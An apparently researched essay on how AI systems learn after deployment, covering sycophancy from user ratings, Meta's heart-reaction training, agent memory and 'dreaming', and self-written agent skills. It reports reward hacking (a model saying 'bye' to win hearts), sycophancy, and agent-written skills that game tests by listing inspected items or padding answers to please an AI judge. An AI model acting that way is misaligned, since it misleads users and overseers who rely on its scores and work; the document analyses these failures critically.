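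The clearest evidence of a change is in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August. OpenAI scored GPT-5's responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's fast model scored 0.052 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. This time the A/B tests measured sycophancy itself, which is an improvement. However, OpenAI doesn't say whether the same grader produced both the reward and the test results. If it did, the model could have learned to score well with that grader while remaining sycophantic in ways that neither test would detect.

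OpenAI has been vaguer about user feedback. Its *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) reports that the company "changed how we use feedback", without explaining how, and that it still tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. HH had done well on daily returns. OpenAI also continuously trains GPT-5's router, which picks the model that answers each request, on signals that include users' preferences and their decisions to switch models. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

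Since then, OpenAI has published more about emotional reliance and mental health than about sycophancy. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, introduced new test sets for both subjects. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May 2026, one of its research leads wrote that the new version improved on sycophancy, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality*. The entry for that update in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describes a more readable and natural style but doesn't mention any known limitations or sycophancy, the behaviour that had prompted the promise.

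A newer check could help with faults that nobody has written a test for. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations, removing the old model's last reply and having the candidate model write a new one. AI graders then look for known and new kinds of misbehaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports a test of this method on about 1.3 million conversations. When the rate of some misbehaviour later changed by at least half, the method usually predicted whether it would rise or fall. Its rate estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, though one was off by a factor of 21.

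This method should be well suited to detecting sycophancy, because sycophancy turns up in everyday conversations and a replay doesn't depend on what users enjoy. But OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention sycophancy, and the method would catch it only if the graders recognised excessive agreement as a fault. It also generates only one reply per conversation, so it would miss a model and a user encouraging each other over many turns.

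Offline and live results disagreed again in August 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that in simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7% for the previous default model to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released the model anyway because its live tests had shown no increase in undesirable responses, and said it would investigate the disagreement. The case for release was stronger than in 2025 because the live tests measured bad responses, not just user satisfaction. The simulated users were also deliberately difficult, so the offline results don't show how often the problem occurs in normal use.

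### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

The best public evidence on training a chatbot for user approval comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji that people can attach to answers from the company's assistant, Meta AI. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart. They trained a model to predict which answers would get one and used its predictions as a reward, alongside existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. They trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in the weight of the heart reward, and tested each on at least a million live prompts.

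| Weight of the heart reward | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Judged by hearts alone, the third version was clearly the best, but it was the least helpful and had learned a reward hack. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The model began saying goodbye for no reason, sometimes turn after turn to a user typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

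The heart reward also conflicted with safety. People rarely give a heart to a refusal, so the predictor sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals. Filtering such examples out of its training data barely helped, and the team relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

Han and colleagues also suggest using the predictor to screen new models. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. It forecasts hearts well, but screening with it would have favoured the third version, so the team recommends combining it with checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

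The smaller gain in hearts is uncertain, with a margin of error that runs from about 0.7% to 19%. The team calculated that range as if every prompt were independent, but Meta assigned whole users to each version, so a few people who give hearts freely could make the true range wider. The study also didn't measure whether the model agreed with false claims. It shows a model becoming more cheerful and less useful, which is related to sycophancy but not the same.

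### How strongly people reward agreement

Researchers had warned about human ratings well before the GPT-4o update. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that matching a user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people would prefer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether the reward, the training algorithm or the combination of the two strengthens sycophancy. In 2025, before GPT-5 came out, Anthropic tested its own models and OpenAI's and found some sycophancy in all of them except OpenAI's o3.

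A Meta study from October 2026 suggests that people's preference for agreeable answers is not simply a liking for flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to assess answers from three large collections of human preferences, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

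But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap rose to 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers in their own conversations. In Community Alignment, a collection designed to capture diverse values, it was −2.3, so people slightly preferred the less agreeable answers. Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three collections to ChatGPT's thumbs ratings, which makes OpenAI's explanation more credible. These differences also suggest that a company could reduce the problem by changing whom it asks and how, or by giving less weight to ratings of the kinds of claims where people reward bad answers.

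Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that chatbots can become more sycophantic without any further training. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A company that removes thumbs-up ratings from its training data could therefore still make its chatbot more sycophantic by giving it a memory.

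## Notes that agents write and revise: memory and dreaming in Claude Managed Agents

Cursor and OpenAI used people's reactions to change a model's weights. A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and let an agent learn through notes in a memory store. Anthropic offers this in Claude Managed Agents, a service that supplies the harness and runs agents for software developers at other companies. In May 2026, Anthropic added "dreaming", a process that reviews past sessions and rewrites the notes.

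### Four operations, and how each goes wrong

A memory store needs operations for writing, retrieving, consolidating and forgetting notes. Consolidating means merging, correcting and pruning notes between sessions.

Writing notes is hard because the agent has to choose what to keep before anyone knows what later sessions will need, as Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) point out in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*. Keeping too much fills the agent's store with trivia, such as how long one test run took, but shortening notes too much removes details that matter. Garg, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MemFail*, give the example of "I am deathly allergic to peanuts" being shortened to "allergic to peanuts".

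Retrieval fails when the right note exists but the agent doesn't find it. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes an old one-line preference, "always target Java 11", that stops turning up in searches because a week of tool logs crowds it out. In *Mem2ActBench* (2026), which tests whether agents use old information when they act, missed retrieval was the most common type of error, even for strong memory systems. Garg and colleagues found that fetching more notes helped little and sometimes made the answers worse.

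To consolidate notes, the software has to distinguish a contradiction from two facts that are both true. If Dan says he likes pizza and later says he hates it, the later note should replace the earlier one. If the later note says he likes burgers, both should stay. None of the four memory systems that Garg and colleagues tested was best at everything, and one that was good at cause and effect was bad at keeping compatible facts side by side.

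An assistant that fails to forget outdated facts may keep enforcing a diet its user has given up. People rarely say when a fact is no longer true. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used 400 scenarios to test how models handle outdated facts, and found that they often accept an outdated assumption in a user's question. Models also had trouble recognizing when one change in a person's life makes other notes invalid.

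These errors matter because models tend to treat their notes as correct. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) reports an experiment that changed only the note supplied to a model. Replacing a correct note with a distorted one raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points in the three models tested.

### How a session reads and writes memory

In Claude Managed Agents, a memory store is a set of text documents that the agent sees as a folder of files. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes the process:

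1. The developer creates a store, gives it a name and description, and can load it with reference material.
2. At the start of a session, the developer attaches up to eight stores. The agent can write to each one unless the developer makes it read-only.
3. The harness adds a short description of each store to the system prompt, with its location and any instructions, such as to check it before every task.
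4. The agent reads and edits the files with its ordinary file tools. Its changes outlast the session and reach any other session that shares the store.

The harness loads the description automatically, but not the notes. A note has no effect unless the agent opens its file, so good file names and instructions matter.

Separate stores let a developer control how far a lesson spreads. A bank could keep its policies in a read-only store for all its agents and give each customer a separate writable store. Developers can also read, correct and delete notes themselves, through Anthropic's web console or its programming interface.

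The service, which is still in beta, allows 10,000 notes per store. Once a store is full, the agent can edit old notes but can't create new ones. Anthropic advises developers to delete stale notes before then or to condense the store by dreaming.

### What dreaming takes in and returns

An agent usually considers only the current session when it writes notes, so its memory store gradually fills with duplicates and contradictions. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on 6 May that Anthropic had announced dreaming as a remedy at its Code with Claude conference.

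According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, a dream takes one existing memory store and the transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions. A Claude model chosen by the developer reads them and builds a new store. The model merges duplicates, replaces stale or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds patterns that no single session would reveal, such as a recurring mistake. The developer can give the model general guidance, for example to focus on coding style, but should edit particular lines directly in the new store.

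A dream usually takes between a few minutes and a few hours. Developers pay the model's normal price for the text it processes, so the cost is roughly proportional to the number and length of the transcripts. If a dream fails or is cancelled, a partly written store remains for the developer to inspect.

The dream never changes the original store. It returns a separate one, which the developer can attach to future sessions or delete. A developer who adopts the new store can still go back to the original, though it will lack any notes that agents have since written to the new one.

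The latest value is a sensible default, but it isn't always right. Suppose a developer on the team that stores times in UTC asks for local time in one customer's report, and the agent notes "use local time". A dream that treated this as a correction would replace a good general rule with a one-off exception.

Dreaming is still a research preview, which runs on recent Claude models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5.

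### Does rewriting notes help?

The best evidence that a recent Claude model can do this kind of work comes from an experiment that imitated dreaming without using Anthropic's service. *Can an LLM dream?* (Zou, 2026) took Claude Opus 5.5 through ten simulated days of conversation and had it rewrite its notes each night. By the end, the notes were limited to about 9% of the length of the conversations. The model answered 76% of questions about the conversations correctly, compared with 14% when its memory held only the most recent messages that fit. That baseline is weak because recent messages rarely contain answers from a week earlier, but the model clearly chose well what to keep.

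Replacing or scrambling messages with passages from *Moby-Dick* did little harm, because the model recognised the text as out of place and left it out. The model was much worse at spotting plausible mistakes. When Zou altered details in 40% of the messages before each rewrite, recall fell to 60%. The model often stored the wrong detail even when another message contained the right one.

Turning experience into general lessons is riskier than keeping facts. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without any memory, gave the model the correct solutions, and had it update its written lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 53% of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the puzzles in one pass, it still solved every one, so the repeated rewriting caused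 the damage. The model had grouped puzzles that worked differently and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied.

The same researchers let newer models manage their own memory over 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 40% without memory to a peak of 58%, then fell to 48%. GPT-5.5's score rose from 78% to 80%, then fell to 68%, below its score without memory.

Dreaming both tidies facts and derives lessons. Tidying facts is probably the safer of the two, especially if each dream starts from the previous one's output. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the original records and consolidating only when there is a reason to. Anthropic's design permits this. Transcripts remain until the developer deletes them, and a later dream can read them again.

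### Human review and a separate grader

Developers can let dreaming update an agent's memory automatically or review the changes first, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026). Each dream produces a separate store, so an automatic update could simply be a program that attaches the new store without anyone reading it. That seems reasonable for notes on opening an awkward file type, but a person should review any note that affects payments or permissions.

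Someone who reviews only the new notes may accept a plausible error, as the model did in Zou's experiment, and won't see that the dream dropped a rule. A careful reviewer would need to compare the old and new stores and check doubtful notes against the transcripts. Anthropic's documentation doesn't describe any test that a new store must pass before agents use it.

A related feature, called outcomes, checks an agent's finished work. The developer writes a rubric, a list of criteria for success. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* recommends specific criteria, such as that a spreadsheet has a price column containing numbers, over vague ones, such as that the data looks good. A second AI, the grader, checks the work against each criterion in its own context window, so the agent's reasoning can't influence it. The grader explains which criteria the work failed, and the agent tries again. The limit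 is three rounds by default and can be raised to 20. The developer can read the explanation but not the grader's internal reasoning.

Anthropic reports that the outcomes feature, also in beta, raised task success by up to 10 points in its own tests. The grader can only check what the rubric covers, so a legal memo could meet every criterion and still rely on a repealed law. Developers could also use the grader to test the memory store a dream produces, by running the same tasks with the old store and the new one and adopting the new one only if the scores did not fall.

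### Harvey's sixfold improvement

According to Anthropic's announcement, agents at Harvey, a company that makes AI for legal work, remembered workarounds for particular file types and tools with dreaming, and their completion rates rose roughly sixfold in Harvey's tests. The announcement doesn't give the baseline rate, the number of tasks, or the definition of completion. It also doesn't specify whether the comparison was with agents that had ordinary memory or none.

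The baseline completion rate is missing, but it was at most about 17%, because a sixfold rise from anything higher would exceed 100%. If many of the failures had the same cause, such as a file the agents couldn't open, a single note could have fixed a large share of them. Companies whose agents already finish most of their tasks can't expect a similar rise.

### Learning on the Job

A controlled study found smaller but substantial gains. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested Spark, their own company's memory system, on 97 simulated customer service tasks at a bank. The agent talked to a customer played by another AI and had to find the right rule among about 700 policy documents. The agent succeeded if the bank's database ended in the correct state.

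The agent attempted every task four times, under three conditions:

- **No memory.** The agent could search the policy documents but kept nothing between attempts.
- **Verdict only.** After each conversation, the agent learned whether it had succeeded. It wrote a rule after a success and a warning about what to avoid after a failure.
- **Correction.** After a failure, the agent also received the correct sequence of actions and wrote a rule based on it.

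The agent wrote its notes only after a conversation ended, so it couldn't store a guess it had made halfway through. Each rule stated a situation and the action to take. In the correction condition, software rejected any rule that left out an essential detail, such as the exact name of a product.

| Model | No memory | Verdict only | Correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
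| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | Not tested | 39.7% |

These success rates are averages over all four attempts, and the learning is easier to see by comparing one attempt with the next. With corrections, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 26 tasks on the first attempt and 48 on the fourth, while its success rate without memory stayed flat. Mistral Large solved 22 of the 84 tasks it had never solved without memory.

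Because each task came up four times, the agent may have stored the answers. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customer behaved differently each time, so the agent had to recognise when a rule applied. They also point out that each model improved when it read the other's notes, but those notes covered the same 97 tasks, so the improvement could still have come from stored answers.

The first attempts are more informative. By the later tasks, the agent's store already held lessons from most of the others, yet its first-attempt success was no better than chance variation would explain. The study therefore shows that notes help when a situation recurs, which is common in customer service, but not that they help with new kinds of task. Each condition ran only once, and the feedback was always correct. Real customers and supervisors make mistakes, some of which the agent would have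 turned into rules.

### One lesson through three sessions

An invented case in the study's format shows how a lesson develops.

In the first session, a customer asks to close a credit card because of its annual fee, but says a free card would be fine. The agent closes the account. The correction shows that it should have switched the customer to the bank's no-fee card, so the agent writes:

> WHEN a customer wants to close a card because of its annual fee, THEN switch them to the no-fee card.

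In the second session, another customer complains about the fee and refuses to consider any other card. The agent finds its note, switches the customer to the no-fee card and fails again. The note had left out an important condition. This time the correction is to close the account, and the agent merges the two lessons:

> WHEN a customer wants to close a card because of its annual fee: IF they would accept a free card, THEN switch them to the no-fee card; IF they refuse any other card, THEN close the account.

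In the third session, a customer again refuses a replacement. The agent searches its memory before acting, finds the merged rule and correctly closes the account.

The result depends on how the lessons are merged. Tablan and colleagues let the agent combine two verified rules only if the merged rule kept both actions word for word. A dream could produce the same merged rule from the two failed sessions. But if it kept only the second lesson because it was newer, agents would start closing the accounts of customers who would have accepted a free card.

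### Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning

A written rule works only if the model follows it. *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses past experience to change a frozen model's choice of action directly. After each task, an AI evaluator scores every step, and the system stores each step's situation s, action a and return G. The return is the sum of the scores from that step onwards, with less weight on later ones.

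When the agent reaches a new situation, the model proposes several actions and gives each a score z, called a logit. The software retrieves similar past experiences and calculates:

- V(s), the average return of all the retrieved experiences
- Q(s, a), the average return of those in which the agent took action a
- A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), the advantage of that action over the average
- z′(s, a) = z(s, a) + β · A(s, a), the new score, where β sets how much experience counts

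In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to find customer reviews on a shop's administration site. The model prefers the "Catalog" menu, with a score of 0.90, to "Marketing", with 0.70, but the reviews are under Marketing. Suppose the software retrieves 12 experiences. In seven the agent clicked Catalog, for an average return of 0.2, and in five it clicked Marketing, for an average of 1.4. The overall average is 0.7. With β set to 1, these invented returns reproduce the new scores in the paper:

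| Action | Old score | Advantage | New score | Old probability | New probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catalog | 0.90 | 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5 | 0.40 | 55% | 27% |
| Marketing | 0.70 | 1.4 − 0.7 = +0.7 | 1.40 | 45% | 73% |

The probabilities assume that these are the only two options. The weights haven't changed, so the model would again give Catalog the higher probability if someone deleted the experiences.

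Li and colleagues prove that this formula best balances a higher expected advantage against staying close to the model's original preferences. The proof takes the estimated advantages as given, so it doesn't guarantee good results when the evaluator's scores are bad. The software sometimes assumes a slightly above-average return for actions untried in similar situations, so that the agent keeps exploring.

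On WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, the agent attempted each task five times. By the last attempt it succeeded 51% of the time, while the same model without learning succeeded 36% of the time. Most of the gain came from the experiences. On the shop administration site, average success was 39% without learning, 48% when the system put the experiences into the prompt, and 52% when it adjusted the scores.

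The experiences also helped with new tasks, unlike the rules in the banking study. When the agent could use only memories from other tasks, it still did 1.5 to 18.6 percentage points better on each of the five websites than it did without learning. The full method cost about $290 to run, compared with roughly $9,900 for a method that trained the weights. However, the cheaper method can't choose an action that the model never proposes.

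### Who can see and correct a lesson

A supervisor at the bank could read the rule about annual fees and notice a missing condition. The stored experiences in Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning are harder to check. A reviewer can see that clicking Marketing received a score of 1.4, but not why the evaluator gave it that score.

Readable notes help only if the right people can get at them. Jayaram and colleagues, who work at IBM, describe a "learning–governance gap". For example, a team's coding agent might learn from a failure that nobody should ever copy one service's test settings to the live system. If that lesson is stored in one developer's tool, the other developers' agents can't use it, the team can't correct it, and it is lost when that developer changes tools. A memory service run by a large provider gives administrators more control, but it may store only preferences and never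 extract the lesson from the failed task.

One proposal is a shared layer of software (middleware) between agents and the places where notes are stored. It would work with different companies' agents and set rules for who can create, approve, edit, share or delete a note. Notes would be private until someone chose to publish them, and each would include a record of where it came from. Notes awaiting approval would not affect any agent.

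IBM's prototype puts part of this into practice. Agents can search for notes and save new ones, while people inspect and consolidate them through separate tools. On AppWorld, a benchmark of multi-step tasks, the prototype raised the share of tasks completed from 69.6% to 73.2%. This is evidence that the memory helps, but it doesn't show whether the governance works. The researchers list approval policies as future work.

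Claude Managed Agents closes part of the gap, because dreaming extracts lessons from past work and developers can inspect and correct the results. But the developer holds these controls, so a bank's customer could check what an agent had noted about them only if the bank built a way to do so. If the bank ran a dream over many customers' sessions, private details could end up in notes that its agents use with every customer.

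The team could have one person approve the note about test settings and put it in a read-only store that all its Claude agents share. The agents couldn't alter the note but could still overlook it, so for a mistake this serious, the team should also have the harness block the copy.

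## Agents that write their own skills: Memento-Skills

The notes in the banking study gave an agent instructions for one situation. Some agents write whole skills for themselves. Researchers at University College London and several other institutions published one such system, Memento-Skills, in March 2026. It starts with five simple skills, such as searching the web, and writes new skills or repairs old ones when it fails at a task.

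### What a skill contains

In Anthropic's format, which is an open standard, a skill is a folder with one required file, SKILL.md. The file opens with a name and a short description, followed by instructions. The folder can also hold scripts, templates and reference documents. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about two million public skills for *SkillsBench*. Of those they could download, 60% were a single file, so most had no separate code.

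At first, the harness shows the agent only each skill's name and description. If a description seems to match the task, the agent loads that skill's instructions, then opens its other files as needed. This keeps a large collection from filling the context, but the agent may never load a good skill whose description is vague.

A remembered fact, such as "this project stores times in UTC", describes how things are, while a skill explains how to do a kind of job. According to Hu and colleagues, an agent should be able to call a skill, check its results and combine it with other skills. In one SkillsBench task, the agent must find the river stations at risk of flooding. A note could name the US Geological Survey's standard statistical method, but the skill also contains the function calls that apply it and explains how to interpret the parameters. With the skill, agents' average success rate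 on this task rose from 1.9% to 68.5%.

Agents that save working code go back at least to *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which played Minecraft. GPT-4 wrote short programs for tasks in the game, and Voyager ran them and kept a searchable library of the ones that worked. It could reuse old programs as parts of new ones.

### From a failed task to a revised skill

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Memento-Skills*, used Gemini 3.1 Flash as the frozen model. Their system handles a task as follows:

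1. **Choose a skill.** A component called the router picks a skill from the library, based on the task and on general tips saved after earlier failures. If nothing fits, the agent can write a new skill on the spot.
2. **Run it.** The model follows the instructions and runs any code.
3. **Judge the result.** An AI judge compares the answer with a reference answer, marks it correct or incorrect, and explains why.
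4. **Attribute the failure.** The system updates the skill's success rate. If the answer was wrong, it also saves a general tip, and a model reads the full record of the attempt to identify the one skill most responsible.
5. **Rewrite or replace the skill.** Normally a model edits the skill's files to deal with the failure. If the skill has failed too often, the system restructures it or writes a new one. Suppose the threshold is a 40% success rate after at least five uses. A skill that has worked three times out of ten would then be due for replacement.
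6. **Test the change.** The system invents a test case, runs it with the updated skill and has the judge score the result. If the skill fails, the system restores the old version.

The agent then tries the original task again, for up to three rounds in the published experiments.

The sixth step blocks revisions that fail a test, a safeguard that dreaming in Claude Managed Agents lacks by default. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) distinguishes skill evolution from unconstrained self-editing by this kind of validation. But one invented test is weak protection. It doesn't repeat the tasks that the old version handled well, so a revision could fix one problem and cause another. It could also miss a security flaw in code that otherwise works.

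The fourth step is also fragile, because a failure doesn't always mean that a skill is faulty. *SkillClaw* (2026), a similar system, has instructions to leave a skill alone if it already contained the right information and the agent ignored it. Without this rule, the system would keep adding warnings to a file that was already correct.

### How the router chooses

Ordinary search picks the skill whose text most resembles the request, so it can pick the wrong one when different tasks use similar words. VentureBeat gives the example of an agent that retrieves a password-reset script for a refund request because both use words related to customer accounts.

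Zhou, Guo and colleagues instead trained a small embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers. It converts each skill d and each request q into such a list, and the score s(d, q) is the dot product of the two lists. The scores then become probabilities:

π(d | q) = exp(s(d, q)/τ) / Σ exp(s(d′, q)/τ)

The sum runs over all skills d′ in the library. The temperature τ controls how strongly the router favours the top score. If a refund skill scores 2 and a password skill scores 1, the refund skill gets a probability of 73% when τ is 1 and 88% when τ is 0.5.

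To make training data, the team took about 3,000 public skills and had an AI model write two kinds of request for each. Some requests needed the skill, and others used similar words but needed something else. A second AI read the full skill files and filtered out bad examples. For each skill d, training reduced this loss:

L = −log [ Σ₊ exp(s(d, q)/τ) / Σ exp(s(d, q)/τ) ]

The upper sum covers the requests that need the skill, and the lower sum covers all the requests in the training batch. The loss falls as the suitable requests take a larger share of the total. The labels came from an AI model's assessment of which skill suited which request, and nobody ran the skills to obtain them. The team nevertheless describes this training as reinforcement learning that optimises for successful execution.

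| Router | Right skill ranked first, invented requests | Suitable first choice, real tasks | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 32% | 29% | 50% |
| Embedding model before training | 54% | 53% | 79% |
| Embedding model after training | 60% | 58% | 80% |

Most of the improvement came from replacing keywords with embeddings, and the special training raised the share of tasks solved by only one percentage point. The agent solved at least 22% of tasks even though its first choice of skill was unsuitable, so a capable model can often work around a bad choice.

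### Results on GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam

Zhou, Guo and colleagues tested the system on GAIA, a set of practical questions that require web browsing and other tools, and on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level academic questions. The baseline was the same system without the ability to attribute failures, rewrite skills or discover new ones. It could still retrieve skills, run them and collect feedback.

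| | GAIA | HLE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training questions | 100 | 788 |
| Test questions | 65 | 342 |
| Training score, first round | 65.1% | 30.8% |
| Training score, last round | 91.6% | 54.5% |
| Test score, baseline | 52.3% | 17.9% |
| Test score, full system | 66.0% | 38.7% |
| Skills in the final library | 41 | 235 |

The training scores are a poor guide to what the agent learned, because it retried the same questions with help from a judge that had the answers. The test scores are a better guide. On HLE, the full system answered about 71 more questions correctly than the baseline, far more than chance would explain. Skills revised on a question in one subject, such as biology, often helped with new questions in that subject.

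The GAIA result is less convincing. The gap is about nine questions out of 65, and chance could account for much of it. The team also found that most skills improved in training were never used in the test, because no test question was similar enough, so it is unclear where the gain came from.

The same pattern appeared in the banking study, where notes helped when a situation recurred. Jun Wang, who advised the Memento-Skills team, told VentureBeat that structured workflows are probably the best setting for the system, and that reliable self-improvement needs a well-designed judge. Such a judge is hard to build outside a benchmark, because a company that already had reference answers for its agent's tasks would have little need for the agent.

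### What the convergence result assumes

The team also cites a mathematical guarantee from Wang's earlier *Memento 2* (2025). In the theorem, the system's state is the task together with the current library. The theorem assumes that rewards never exceed R_max in size, and that a reward's value is multiplied by a factor γ, less than one, for each step it lies in the future. Under these conditions, a method that repeatedly evaluates and improves the router's choices, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference policy, converges on the best retrieval policy.

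This is a result about choosing skills. It doesn't show that an AI's rewrite will make a skill better, and if the judge's rewards are wrong, the best policy according to those rewards may be a bad one. A related bound covers the gap between the system and the best possible agent:

performance gap ≤ 2R_max / (1 − γ)² × (ε + δ)

Here ε is the model's error when it applies a skill to a task somewhat different from those the skill covers, and δ is the error from retrieving the wrong skill. As the library grows, each new task should be closer to an existing skill, so both errors should shrink.

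The bound can be very loose. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.9, no agent can earn more than 10 in total. The multiplier is 200, so a combined error of 0.05 gives a bound of 10, which rules nothing out. Zhou, Guo and colleagues interpret the shrinking gains over successive HLE rounds as the convergence the theory predicts. But gains would probably shrink anyway when an agent keeps retrying the same questions, because it fixes the easiest failures first.

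### One skill before and after revision

*Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes how a related system, SkillMorph, revised a skill for building servers that let AI models use other software.

The skill had led to failures on two tasks. In the first, the agent loaded documents into a temporary database through one connection and searched for them through another. Such a database is private to its connection, so the search found no documents. In the second, the agent tested its server and then shut it down by force. It never checked whether the server would stop by itself when the user disconnected, and the server kept running.

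SkillMorph found that both mistakes came after the agent had read the same reference file, which had no rule about either problem. The skill's testing instructions were also incomplete, so SkillMorph changed three sections together:

| Section | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building and running | No rule on sharing a temporary database or closing it | Use one connection throughout; close the database when input ends |
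| Quality checklist | No check for either problem | A check for each new rule |
| Testing | Recommends one inspection tool, with no alternative | Adds a procedure that works without the tool: start the server, list its functions, call them, and check the error messages |

With the revised skill, the agent passed every check on both tasks. It also passed a third task that SkillMorph hadn't used for the revision. The old skill had failed that task in the same two ways. A single example chosen by the system's designers is weak evidence, but the third task is the right kind of test, and a stronger one than the invented case in Memento-Skills.

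SkillMorph also runs each task several times and compares failures with successes before attributing a failure to a skill, which helps distinguish faulty instructions from bad luck. On a software engineering benchmark, the share of tasks the agent solved in all three attempts was 30% higher than with the original skills.

### Human-written and self-written skills

Memento-Skills did not compare its agent-written skills with human-written ones. Li and colleagues compared the two kinds in SkillsBench, which has 87 tasks in areas such as finance, cybersecurity and natural science. An agent succeeds at a task if its work passes ordinary software tests. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, human-written skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

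For three of those combinations, the researchers also had the agent write its own skills. One session read the task and wrote the skills, with instructions not to solve the task. A fresh session then attempted the task with only those skills.

| Agent | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-written skills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
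| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The self-written skills appear to have made every agent worse. Some contained serious mistakes. On a task about measuring vital signs by radar, the agent's own script accepted an implausible result because its limits were too loose, while the human-written skill included a cross-check. The clearest success was a kind of cheating, because the skill listed the exact items the test would inspect.

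However, bad skills can't explain the whole decline. In 10 of 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs that the researchers examined, the agent never opened its skills. An agent that ignores a skill should do about as well as one that has none, so something else about these runs may have lowered the scores. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on agent skills, reports a fall of only 1.3 percentage points on an earlier version of the benchmark. I therefore think these self-written skills didn't help, but I put less weight on the evidence that they did harm.

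The experiment also gave the agents nothing to learn from, because each agent wrote its skill after seeing the task and used it immediately, as *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out. Memento-Skills revises a skill after it has failed, which should be easier. *Skill∞* (2026) supports this view. On SkillsBench tasks, the agent scored 60.7% with skills that the paper's system had repeatedly optimised, 56.4% with human-written skills, 45.5% with no skills and 42.9% with skills it had simply written for itself. These figures cannot be compared with those in the table above, because the benchmark's tasks have changed between versions, as *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) explains. The optimised skills were also specific to each task, so they may not transfer to other work.

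### ContinualSkillBench

An agent in regular use builds its library over many different tasks. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) imitates this with 100 tasks each in law, finance, healthcare, mathematics and office work. The tasks go from easy to hard, and later ones often need abilities practised in earlier ones. In finance, an agent first finds figures in a table, then calculates growth rates, and eventually writes a program to work out a company's cost of capital.

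After each task, the agent receives a score and feedback, and can create or edit skills. The researchers compared this agent with one that started afresh on every task. Keeping experience from earlier tasks raised the average score in 13 of 15 combinations of model and field, with an average gain of 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1.

But an agent that keeps its experience also keeps its earlier work and feedback in context. To isolate the effect of skills, Guan and colleagues added a third condition, in which the agent kept this history but couldn't write skills. They ran it with two models in three fields, and scored only tasks where every condition produced a valid answer:

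| Condition | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Start afresh each time | 0.469 |
| Keep history, no skill writing | 0.585 |
| Keep history and write skills | 0.582 |

Having the agent write its own skills did not improve its results on average. It tended to help on tasks with one exact answer and hurt on open-ended questions, perhaps because the agent stuck too closely to an earlier solution. Skills could still be useful to an agent that runs for months, as a compact substitute for a history too long to keep in context, but this experiment didn't test that.

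Some of the learning was also specific to the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a skill for medical questions that listed vaccination schedules, but also gave the file name for the answer and advised covering several topics because an AI judge might grade the response. That advice would raise a score without improving the medical guidance.

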